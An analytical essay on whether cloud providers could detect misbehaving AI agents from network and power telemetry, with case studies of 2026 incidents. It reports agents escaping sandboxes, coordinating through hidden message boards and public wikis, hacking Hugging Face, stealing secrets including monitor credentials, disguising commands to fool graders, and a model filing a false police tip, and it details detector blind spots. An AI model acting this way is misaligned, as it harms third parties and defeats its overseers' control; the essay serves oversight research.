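Power draw and chip counters show how hard the hardware is working and, with some analysis, what kind of job it is running. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers in 2023 and 2024 and found that many already used such data to understand customers' workloads and tune their services. Memory scans can also identify a program by name. The prompts, scoring rules and trajectories would explain all the other data, but cloud services are typically designed so that providers can't keep or inspect them.

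Agent training has made the middle layers harder to interpret than they were a few years ago. When Heim and colleagues listed the signs of a frontier training run in 2024, one was that it exchanged little data with the internet. That was true of models learning from a fixed set of text. But an agent learning to write software may download packages and read documentation throughout training, so an unfamiliar connection is now much weaker evidence that something has gone wrong.

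A developer can also run many sandboxes on one machine, and they often share its network address. The provider can then tell that the machine contacted a mining server at 3:14 a.m., but not which sandbox did it. Only the developer's logs can match that time to an episode.

### How a mining detector works

Most cryptocurrency miners join a pool, a server that hands out pieces of work and pays for the results. The mining program has to keep contacting the pool, and a network detector can look for that traffic.

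Amazon's detector, GuardDuty, starts with three kinds of record, according to AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources*: traffic records, domain lookups, and a history of the commands that people and programs give to the customer's AWS account. It doesn't get the lookups if the customer uses a resolver other than AWS's. GuardDuty copies the records, extracts the fields it needs and discards the rest. The customer has to enable GuardDuty, and pays by usage after a 30-day trial.

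GuardDuty's basic rule for cryptocurrency mining raises a high-severity alert when a machine contacts an address or looks up a name that AWS associates with cryptocurrency. AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types* describes dozens of other alerts, many of which would also fit the behavior of a runaway agent. These include alerts for contact with servers that control botnets, floods of traffic that suggest an attack, scans of other machines, and repeated guessing of SSH passwords.

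Some of these rules compare a machine's activity with its own past activity instead of with a list. GuardDuty reports, for example, when a machine uses a port it never used before or sends an unusual amount of data to one destination. These rules could catch behavior that nobody has listed, but they could also go off constantly during agent training, because a half-trained agent keeps trying new things. AWS lets customers suppress alerts they expect, and a busy developer may well suppress one that points to dangerous behavior.

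Training also makes one common sign of cryptocurrency mining unreliable, because training clusters normally use GPUs heavily around the clock. In an undated post on its security blog, AWS tells customers to watch for connections to known mining ports and for sustained heavy use of processors or GPUs that doesn't fit their normal business. The same post describes a small monitoring program that can detect mining software as it runs, but only on the machines of customers who turn the feature on. Even when mining is detected, it isn't always a breach of AWS's terms, because AWS can approve it in writing.

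Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection is part of the hypervisor and periodically scans a virtual machine's memory from outside. It checks for known signs of cryptocurrency mining software, including program names, patterns of processor use, and hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from pages of memory. Google started with mining because 86 percent of the compromised cloud machines in a Google threat report were doing it, according to the launch announcement, Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*. Google Cloud also uses the scanner to find rootkits, programs that hide an intruder deep in the operating system.

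This detector needs no software inside the virtual machine, so an agent that gains full control of the machine still can't switch it off from there. For a developer worried about its own agent, that is an advantage over a monitor inside the sandbox. Google turns the scans on automatically for organizations with the Premium tier of its security product, but those organizations can turn them off. The method depends on a hypervisor, so it doesn't work on most bare-metal machines.

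Alibaba's firewall works at the edge of the network. Alibaba Cloud's *Protection policy* describes a module that matches addresses, domain names and web links against more than 20 types of threat, including mining, botnet control servers, scanning and password guessing. The customer enables the module and chooses its response to each type, and pay-as-you-go customers pay extra. In its guide to defending against mining, Alibaba Cloud tells the customer to select the blocking mode and switch on basic protection.

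Alibaba Cloud builds its threat lists partly from attacks its sensors record across the whole cloud, and it trains machine-learning models on attack samples to help detect unknown threats. This somewhat supports the argument that a provider can use an incident affecting one customer to protect the others. The argument would apply to agents only if someone labeled their misbehavior as such, which even the ROME team didn't manage at first.

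All three companies sell detection mainly as a service to the customer, who gets the alerts. This is weaker than the "outside safety layer" supporters have in mind, because a careless developer can decline to buy it. AWS seems able to do more. GuardDuty analyzes its own stream of traffic records even when the customer has never set up traffic logging, so AWS can generate the records without the customer's help. AWS also runs some monitoring of its own. Its *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* credits both GuardDuty and the company's "automated security monitoring systems" with spotting miners who used stolen login details from November 2, 2025. The obstacles to watching every account's traffic data are therefore probably more commercial and legal than technical.

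### What encryption removes

Ordinary encryption protects data as it travels between two machines. It stops a provider from reading the contents of an agent's connections but leaves their addresses, times and volumes visible, so it has little effect on detectors that work from lists of bad addresses.

Some firewalls, including Alibaba Cloud's, can get around this by decrypting and inspecting outbound traffic that uses TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. The firewall usually encrypts the data again before sending it on. Inspection of this kind works only if the customer's machines trust the firewall to intercept their connections. A developer might reasonably agree to this for its sandboxes, which shouldn't need to send secrets anywhere. But the ROME agent's tunnel used SSH, a different protocol, so TLS inspection would not have revealed its contents.

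Confidential computing further limits what a provider can see, because it keeps data encrypted in the machine's memory while programs use it. Google's scanner doesn't process the memory of confidential machines. Developers have a good reason to adopt confidential computing, which is to protect their weights from theft, but doing so would also block the provider's best view of which programs are running.

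The provider still has a run's traffic records, power measurements and chip-hours, because it has to deliver packets, supply electricity and send a bill.

The same hardware could also supply the proofs Heim and colleagues hope to have about a run. Before the customer's software starts, a confidential machine can measure it and sign the measurement with a key built into the chip. The provider checks the signature and learns which software the machine loaded, without seeing the data. A developer could use this to prove that its sandboxes started with particular network limits, or that a particular monitor was running. But these proofs would cover only the developer's software, and a genuine monitor can still miss what the agent does.

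### Can a provider tell what kind of work a chip is doing?

Workload classification means inferring the kind of computing from telemetry alone, which is possible because different jobs use a chip differently. Answering a prompt takes only a forward pass, in which the data goes through the network once. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An optimizer update then changes the weights. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as answering prompts for the same amount of text.

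In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that distinguished between AI workloads of ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. They doubted that this accuracy would carry over to real data centers, since researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few types of machine. They also warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if an error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The 2026 studies achieve higher accuracy, but not all of them test under more realistic conditions.

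Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine counters that Nvidia chips routinely report, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They read the counters once a second, which doesn't measurably slow the chip. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop part to the data-center B200, they trained models, served models, and did unrelated work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They then fitted a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to detect whether a chip was training a model.

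The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time, and it mislabeled 3.06 percent of non-training work as training. On undisguised work, its accuracy stayed above 99 percent even on a chip model it had not been trained on. This matters to providers, who add new chips every year and would not want to rebuild the classifier each time.

This would be the cheapest of the four methods for a cloud provider to adopt. But it relies on software on the machine to read the counters, so it matters who controls that software. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer doesn't control the underlying operating system, hypervisor or hardware. That assumption fits a virtual machine reasonably well, but not a bare-metal machine.

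An outside sensor avoids the problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled it about ten million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models left out of its training data. The clearest sign of training was a noticeable drop in power during the optimizer update, because the chip spends that phase moving data in memory.

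The researchers were considering international agreements, under which an inspector would need permission to attach a probe. A cloud provider owns the cables, so it already has access, but it would still need a probe and a fast recorder for every chip, or evidence that one probe can cover several.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined whether a single power meter for a whole facility could detect AI training. When thousands of chips train one model together, they all compute and then all pause to exchange results, about once a second, and the facility's power draw rises and falls with them. The frequency of this cycle drifts as some machines slow down, so the paper used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that tracks a drifting frequency through noise. In five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96 percent of training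 runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

These recordings came from a simulation because real facility measurements are proprietary. In the simulation, one job also accounts for 90 percent of the peak computing power behind the meter, which may be realistic for a data center built for one laboratory but not for a building shared by hundreds of cloud customers.

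The study's appendix contains a more basic warning. The researchers simulated five loads that were not training, or at least trained nothing:

- a program that goes through every step of training and then throws the result away
- a program that does the calculations for an update but never makes one
- an ordinary computing loop with a similar rhythm
- a power-management circuit that switches up and down
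- a server that receives its requests in regular bursts

They tried three ways of classifying the recordings, and each separated training from normal serving perfectly. All three labeled each of the five loads as training in at least 97 percent of the recordings. Kimpson and colleagues explain that any detector will flag two loads equally often if they produce the same power trace. The last three loads on the list could plausibly run in an honest operator's data center.

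A different approach is to check whether the chip is doing what its operator declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 running a small language model. He fitted a detector to the permitted work, serving the model and sitting idle, without giving it any examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training. On the test day it caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training that he scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip served the model for less than half an hour of that time and was otherwise idle, so the false-alarm rate on a busy machine could be much higher.

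An alarm from this detector means the chip is doing undeclared work, not necessarily training. The detector was also in alarm almost continuously when the chip did undeclared non-AI work. It also depends heavily on a complete declaration. When Kimpson left the idle state out of the reference recordings, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip sat idle.

Deliberate disguise lowers the accuracy of these methods, in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases to between 43 and 87 percent.

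### Training is not the same as danger

The methods in these studies distinguish training from serving, from other computing, or from what the operator declared. This would help a regulator find a secret training run, or help a provider check a customer's claim to be serving a finished model. None of the studies tested whether an agent in training was behaving safely. Using these methods, Alibaba Cloud would have learned that the ROME team was training a model, which the team had never concealed.

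When an agent fakes its unit tests, the chips do the same kind of arithmetic as they would for an honest solution. Kimpson and colleagues' point about identical traces applies here too. If *X* is everything the provider can measure, and *X* has the same distribution whether the agent cheats or not, then for any detector

P(alarm | cheating) = P(alarm | honest work).

The provider can raise the first number only by raising the second. Real traces would differ slightly, since a fake solution might be shorter, but a provider would have to know the task to interpret the difference.

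Agent training is also hard for the classifiers to identify. Most of such a run consists of rollouts, in which the model produces text. The chips are then doing the same kind of work as when they serve a finished model, so a classifier that labeled much of the run "not training" would be correct about what those chips were doing. Rahman and Tajdari's training runs include standard supervised training, fine-tuning and large models spread over many chips, but no reinforcement learning. Kimpson and colleagues' method needs a regular rhythm of activity across the facility, but a rollout can spend minutes waiting for a tool.

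Cryptocurrency mining is the partial exception, because an agent that diverts training chips to mining changes what those chips do. Rahman and Tajdari's data include 36 mining runs that their classifier had to distinguish from training. Kimpson's method looks even more promising, because a developer could declare what each chip is for and the provider could report any departure. I expect either method would catch a large diversion of training chips, even if the traffic went to an address that no one had listed.

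It would work less well on the machines that run the sandboxes. Kimpson notes that anomalies are hard to detect when the permitted behavior is open-ended. Sandboxes are very open-ended, because they execute whatever commands a half-trained model writes. The developer can't supply a complete recording of normal behavior, because the agent will keep doing new things, most of them harmless.

How well a provider can see dangerous behavior therefore depends heavily on the type of behavior. It has a decent chance of noticing mining, scanning, attacks on outsiders and contact with known bad addresses. A quiet connection to an unlisted server leaves a record, but the provider has little reason to single it out. Cheating inside the sandbox is nearly invisible to the provider. If a developer is deliberately training a harmful model, telemetry may show that a large run is under way, but not what the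 model is learning.

### How few false alarms are few enough?

Suppose again that a provider hosts 10,000 training runs, but that only 10 are dangerous and its detector catches 95 percent of those. (These figures are invented too.) If *f* is the chance that a safe run sets off the detector, the share of alerts that are real is

(10 × 0.95) / (10 × 0.95 + 9,990 × *f*).

| Chance of a false alarm per safe run | False alarms | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
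| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | About 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 0.01% | About 1 | 9.5 | 90% |

The catch rate hardly matters here. Even if a detector caught every case, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would make about ten out of eleven of its alarms false. A provider needs a very low false-alarm rate, which is hard to judge from an accuracy figure like "98 percent."

These rates are also per run, while a detector checks the same run over and over. One false alarm in 8.8 hours, Kimpson's result on a single chip, sounds infrequent. A 30-day run lasts 720 hours, so at that pace each chip would produce about 80 of them. (He had only one false alarm to go on, so the true pace is very uncertain.)

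A provider can improve on this by accumulating evidence over time. Kimpson and colleagues combined the scores from successive five-minute windows and raised an alarm only when the total became very unlikely for a facility that wasn't training. They set the limit at a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm per run, and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. That roughly matches the middle row of the table, though for the easier question of whether training was happening. The delay is acceptable for a training run that lasts weeks, but an agent can finish an attack before the second window closes.

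Whether a given false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on what the provider does with the alert. Suppose a large run uses 10,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each. A wrongful suspension of one day wastes

10,000 × 24 × $2.50 = $600,000

in rent alone, before counting idle staff, a delayed product, or the work lost since the developer last saved a copy of the model. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate there are about 10.5 wrongful suspensions for every correct one. If every run were this large, a correct suspension would have to prevent more than $6.3 million of harm on average to justify the policy. With a rate of 0.01 percent, the figure falls to about $63,000.

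Stopping an attack on a hospital would easily pass either test, but stopping an agent from mining cryptocurrency on chips its developer has paid for would probably fail the first.

False alarms cost far less if the provider phones customers instead of suspending them. If looking into an alert takes $200 of an engineer's time, then even at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, false alarms cost customers about $2,100 for each dangerous run the provider finds. Most developers would gladly pay that. The same detector can be accurate enough for notifying customers but far too crude for suspending them, so arguments about whether detection "works" are rarely productive unless they specify the response.

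Blocking a single connection falls somewhere in between. A mistaken block does almost no harm if the machine had no need to contact a mining server, but it might stall thousands of chips if the machine was downloading data for the run.

### The test that would settle it

The missing experiment would test whether known cases of agent misbehavior can be detected from provider-side data alone. It would start with training runs whose developers have kept full logs. People with access to the logs would label the episodes in which the agent mined cryptocurrency, scanned a network, opened an outside connection or cheated on a test. A second team would get only the data a cloud provider has for the same hours (traffic records, domain lookups, and power and chip counters) and would say which runs it would have flagged and when.

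The safe runs in the sample would need to be chosen as carefully as the dangerous ones. They should include agents that download software, engineers who log in through SSH tunnels, and authorized security research, because these are what a provider would mistake for an attack. The test should also include some kinds of misbehavior that were left out of the examples used to build the detector. Otherwise it would show only that the detector recognizes what its designers had already thought of.

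The most useful result would be the share of episodes that the provider caught but the developer's own monitors missed, reported separately for each kind of misbehavior. An overall score would be misleading because many easy mining cases could hide a failure to catch anything else.

Measuring the false-alarm rate would take the most data. If a detector raises no alarms in *n* safe runs, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent therefore takes about 300 safe runs without an alarm, and showing that it is below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000. A university can't test a detector on that many runs, but a hyperscaler could if its customers agreed to have their runs included.

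Developers could partly test what a provider can see by replaying recorded trajectories in a closed network while the provider's instruments are running. A replay would reproduce the commands and much of the load on the machines. It would be a weaker test of detectors that look for servers on a list of known mining pools, because a stand-in server on the test network wouldn't be on the list unless the testers added it.

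Companies that both rent out machines and train agents on them, such as Alibaba and Google, could start with their own records. The ROME team did part of this work when it matched the firewall's alerts to episodes in its logs. Because it started from the alerts, it could explain what the firewall caught but not count what it missed. To count the misses, someone would have to start from the agent's bad episodes and check how many had set off an alert.

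## Whether outside alarms would have helped in the 2026 incidents

OpenAI has published enough detail about one large incident to attempt a rough version of that count. Between May and July 2026, its agents repeatedly got onto the internet without permission and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI lists what the agents did, often to the minute, and what its own alarms detected.

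Some of this happened in training runs and some in evaluations, which give a model test tasks without adjusting its weights. A rule telling providers to police "training runs" would not, if read strictly, have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation. Providers would struggle to apply the distinction anyway, because agents do much the same things on the rented machines in both cases.

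| Date (2026) | What the agents did | Type of run | Who noticed | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 8–13 | Tried to get out through an internal package service; left notes there for each other | Training | Nobody, in OpenAI's account | None |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the package service | Training | An OpenAI team, around that time | The leaders of the July response did not know what the team had seen |
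| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the package service; scanned the internal network | Evaluation | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Staff traced the scan to the evaluation and let it continue |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Evaluation | OpenAI's monitoring systems | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Evaluation | Hugging Face | Hugging Face removed the intruder and published a notice on July 16 |
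| July 19 | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster | Evaluation | OpenAI's monitoring tool | OpenAI stopped the runs and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

### The first escapes, in training

On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but its sandbox had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get out through Artifactory, a service inside OpenAI's network that supplied the sandboxes with software packages, and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the same service asking for a missing file. Other agents found the notes and answered them, and by May 26 some had found a flaw that made the service fetch things from the internet for them. (Willison (2026), a software developer who drew up a timeline from an OpenAI conference talk, wondered whether the May "training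 run" was really an evaluation. OpenAI's later report confirms that it was training.)

OpenAI describes its sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud, so this traffic probably crossed a cloud provider's network, though OpenAI doesn't name the provider. The traffic would not have looked very strange, because the package service existed to download things from the internet and one of the sites the agents used was Hugging Face, which AI developers visit often. A firewall could have identified the bad connections only if someone had given it a short list of permitted destinations, and OpenAI was better placed than the provider to write that list. None of the published accounts mentions an alarm from a provider.

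An alarm in May could have been more valuable than one in July, because the agents were still learning. OpenAI later found that in at least one training run behind the model that led the attack, agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on and sometimes earned a reward for it. But OpenAI's own team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage still didn't know about the board or understand its significance. A provider's alert might have gone directly to the security staff, or it might have gone no further than the team that already knew.

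### The alert of June 27

By late June, agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can write working attacks on known software flaws. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which ones respond. Staff found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

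A cloud provider's detector could well have caught the scan too, but OpenAI's staff would have learned nothing new from a second alert. They had already traced the traffic to the agents, the step that took the ROME team so long. OpenAI doesn't explain why the staff let the run continue, but a port sweep during a hacking test is easy to dismiss as part of the test.

OpenAI knew the task and had correctly identified the cause, but it still made the wrong decision. This complicates the argument that only the developer knows what the agent was supposed to do. A provider could have prevented what followed only by blocking traffic or suspending machines against the judgment of a customer who had just investigated.

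### Who could have seen the July attack

The July attack was much larger. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated it with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the rebuilt message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents went to Hugging Face looking for solutions and for information about how OpenAI would score them.

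Hugging Face noticed the attack from its own logs. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used a language model to sort through security signals, and that the connections between those signals exposed the break-in. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system was responsible, but not which model. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer worried about its own data, it still did not know that its agents were the attackers.

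The attack crossed the networks of several companies, and a cloud provider would have had records of at least some of the connections. But the agents sent much of their traffic through ordinary public websites, including screenshot and text-sharing services, so a list of known criminal addresses would have been little help. The volume of data would not have stood out much either, since one of the larger thefts was a 731-megabyte file, a trivial download for an AI laboratory. On July 9, one of OpenAI's own network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but OpenAI doesn't report that this set off an alarm, and the agent later found a way around the control.

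The alert that finally worked came on July 19 and concerned attacks on OpenAI itself. A monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls, which are requests that programs make to obtain or use access rights. Cloud detectors such as GuardDuty can watch for these too, but OpenAI doesn't say who supplied its tool or whether its cloud provider saw the same calls.

OpenAI acted on this alert, but more slowly than the agents did. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. By 14:43, agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud storage service. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them, but an attacker with those credentials might be able to interfere with the alarm. Traffic records on a provider's side of the network would have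 been harder to reach.

METR's findings support the same argument for outside records. The agents wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Agents successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

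### The sandbox on Modal

The attack on Hugging Face also involved a third company, Modal, a cloud provider that rents out computing for AI. A Modal customer had hosted an application there for CyberGym, an evaluation related to ExploitGym. The application compiled and ran code from anyone on the internet without requiring a login. On July 9, an OpenAI agent found the application and took control of the customer's container, the isolated space in which it ran. Agents then used the container as a base to attack Hugging Face.

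Hugging Face later recovered logs from this sandbox and used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions over five days, according to the passages skybrian quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. So the machines on Modal held some of the best evidence of the attack, but Modal itself may not have seen it, because the logs were inside a customer's container.

Modal says the attack did not compromise its platform or isolation and did not affect any other customer's work. It adds that open endpoints are never the default and that it offers customers authentication, network and monitoring controls. Its chief technology officer made the same point about the platform in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Neither statement covers whether Modal noticed anything unusual or warned its customer, nor do the accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

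The activity would have been hard to judge from its code alone, because the application was meant to run strangers' attack programs. The network traffic was more unusual. Over four days, the container relayed requests through short-lived tunnels, posted results to public text-sharing sites, and joined Hugging Face's private network with a stolen key, none of which a code-testing application has an obvious need to do. Modal could have noticed the unusual traffic if it had known what the application normally did, or if the customer had restricted outbound traffic, as Modal recommends.

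An alarm at Modal would also have gone to the wrong people at first, because the customer who left the application open was not running the agents. Someone would have had to trace the incoming commands back to OpenAI's network and persuade OpenAI to look. This was possible in principle, since Hugging Face told OpenAI on July 20 that the address name of its package service had appeared in the investigation.

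A provider would have had little time to act, however. The main break-in began on Saturday, July 11, and in under 13 hours the agents went from running code on one machine to having high-level access across several clusters. Under AWS's usual notice period of two business days, the customer's reply would have been due on Tuesday, July 14, the day after the attack ended. A provider could have skipped the wait, but only if somebody had recognized the attack over the weekend.

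### Agents on public websites

In a separate case, OpenAI agents had permission to read the web but wrote messages to each other on DSEWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming site. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes the task as some sort of web-research benchmark, but also suggests that the agents were in training. It isn't clear which is right.

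A human moderator noticed the messages on June 2 and started deleting them. Two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits in seven days, and one of them warned the others that somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order. The activity stopped on June 22 and returned briefly in early July. The public learned of it only in September, when the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, published its findings.

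Nearly all of this traffic crossed a large provider's network. About 98.5 percent of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Even in the busiest week, though, 13,000 edits works out to

13,000 / (7 × 24 × 60) ≈ 1.3 per minute,

and the agents made them with the type of web request that normally just fetches a page. Microsoft would have had little reason to notice. The moderator had an excellent reason, because hardly anybody had edited the wiki in ten years.

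A provider might have been more useful for working out who was responsible. Satter and Seetharaman report that investigators also traced some agent activity on other sites to Azure addresses, but such an address identifies the cloud, not the customer. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites but could not link most of the new ones to a company. Microsoft could probably have matched an Azure address and a time to an account. None of these reports mentions whether anyone asked it to, or whether it contacted OpenAI on its own initiative.

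Outsiders found many of the later cases. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that the Nightingale group and other researchers identified at least 12 more sites. On September 23, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported attacks on Australian government sites, a US data platform and a university library, and traced similar activity back to at least March. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, adds that Australia's government learned only on September 10 of a June intrusion into an agency holding Medicare data. Transluce also found failed attempts to break into a cryptocurrency exchange in September. Those attempts may have come closest to what cloud detectors look for, but there is no report that any provider flagged them.

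OpenAI's own count rose substantially. In a July 28 update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials on other services. By September 26 it had notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In October it disclosed four more incidents, including two it rated critical, which it had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

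These cases also bear on the claim that developers have reasons to overlook dangerous behavior. Willison quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew about the wiki for weeks and that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, resisted attempts to widen the inquiry. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged the investigation. If Reuters is right, the resistance came after the incident and concerned disclosure more than detection, so it supports compulsory reporting more than it supports a second firewall.

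### Anthropic's cases, and evaluations elsewhere

Anthropic has reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. A cloud provider, without the agents' instructions, could hardly have done the same.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on October 9, describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal. The cases come from evaluations and internal use, not from training runs.

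In one of the incidents, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported that the site marked the tip as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". On the network, the tip was a single web form, of the size a person would submit, sent to a legitimate site over a connection that was probably encrypted. It would not have looked abnormal to any provider, and no provider is reported to have raised an alarm. A provider would have had to read the form to see the problem.

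The UK government's AI Security Institute found in July that every model it tested tried at least sometimes to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, as Axios noted in its report on Modal. A provider has almost no chance of seeing a model cheat if the model stays inside its sandbox. Outsiders could detect OpenAI's agents only once the agents searched other people's computers for answers.

### Too few alarms, or too little response?

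People who want providers to act as a safety layer can point out that Hugging Face, a wiki moderator and a handful of volunteers noticed things that OpenAI had missed or not disclosed, partly because they looked at different evidence. That supports the general case for independent observers, but these observers were victims, website owners and researchers reading public pages. Unlike in the ROME incident, no published account credits a cloud provider with the first warning in any of these cases.

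The opposite reading is that OpenAI had enough alarms and responded badly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the technical report in roughly these terms, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of the signals. This reading is mostly right for May and June, when OpenAI's staff saw the forbidden internet access and then the port sweep, and the runs continued. OpenAI responded firmly to only one early signal, the July outage, which had broken something it needed.

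It fits the attack on Hugging Face less well. Between July 11 and July 19, OpenAI's responders seem to have received no alert that their agents were inside another company's systems. A warning from a provider would have been new information, and OpenAI's conduct on July 19 and 20 suggests that it would have acted within a day. That might still have been too late to prevent most of the damage, but it could have shortened the attack. However, it is unclear whether any provider knew enough to send the warning. OpenAI's provider could see connections to popular websites, while Modal could see strange traffic from a customer with no connection to the evaluation.

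### What the developers changed

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym and, by July 25, had stopped all training of the model that led the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks, according to Nolan's report on the Transluce findings. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI's main new safeguard is wider use of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI already monitored many training runs this way, but not the evaluations in which the agents attacked Hugging Face. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. Exempting weaker models may be a mistake, because Anthropic's false police tip came from one of its smaller models.

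OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It reached that conclusion after studying the attack, so the estimate is probably optimistic. But unlike a firewall, these monitors can read what agents write, and the agents often wrote down what they were doing. One described its conduct as "attacking third-party HF using leaked token."

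When a monitor raises one of its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On July 19, this would have meant a pause around 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the secrets. The rule could have mattered even more on June 27, when staff had a genuine alert but decided that it didn't justify stopping. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to stop if OpenAI classed a port sweep as that severe.

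The rule would also make an outside alarm more useful if OpenAI applied it to alerts from cloud providers, but its published plan doesn't mention them. The plan does call for two separate layers of network isolation, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster, so OpenAI accepts the case for independent controls but intends to run them itself. Transluce found evidence of similar activity in mid-September, weeks after OpenAI announced stricter controls on August 18. This is a reason to doubt that OpenAI's own controls are enough, although the evidence doesn't show which control failed.

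Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations and adopted a default block on most outbound traffic. A block like this would also help a cloud provider, because when a sandbox may contact only a few approved destinations, any attempt to reach another is suspicious. That should greatly reduce false alarms. The customer could write the list of approved destinations, and the provider could enforce it on equipment outside the agents' reach. The provider would still need to watch traffic to those destinations, because OpenAI's agents got out through the package service their sandboxes were allowed to use.

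## What enforcement against cryptocurrency mining and botnets achieved

No cloud provider is known to have given the first warning in the 2026 incidents, but providers have much more experience with cryptocurrency mining and botnets. That record is the best available guide to how well they would police AI agents. Much of the careful research dates from 2008 to 2019, before some of today's detectors existed, and some of it covers hosting companies and internet service providers (ISPs, the companies that connect homes and offices) rather than cloud providers.

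### Free computing and hijacked accounts

Renting a cloud machine at full price to mine cryptocurrency usually costs more than the coins are worth, so people who mine in the cloud look for ways to make somebody else pay.

Software companies give away small amounts of computing to attract customers, and miners opened these free accounts in bulk. In 2021 GitLab, which runs programmers' automated builds and tests, began asking new free users for a payment card, and Docker withdrew a similar free service. Both companies blamed miners. Heroku, a hosting service, ended its free plans in 2022, citing fraud and abuse. AWS bans mining by users of its free tier, according to The Block's *Microsoft prohibits crypto mining on online services without permission*.

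GitLab, Docker and Heroku dealt with miners by making free computing harder to get, including for honest students and hobbyists, rather than by relying on better detectors.

Miners can also hijack a paying customer's account. Google's November 2021 report covered only 50 hijacked machines, of which 43 (86 percent) were used for mining (The Block's *Hacked cloud accounts are being used to mine crypto, says Google* (2021) quotes the passage). Attackers used about five to scan the internet for weak systems and four to attack other targets, based on the percentages in Anvilogic's *Google Cloud Threat Horizons* (2021). Some machines were used for more than one purpose.

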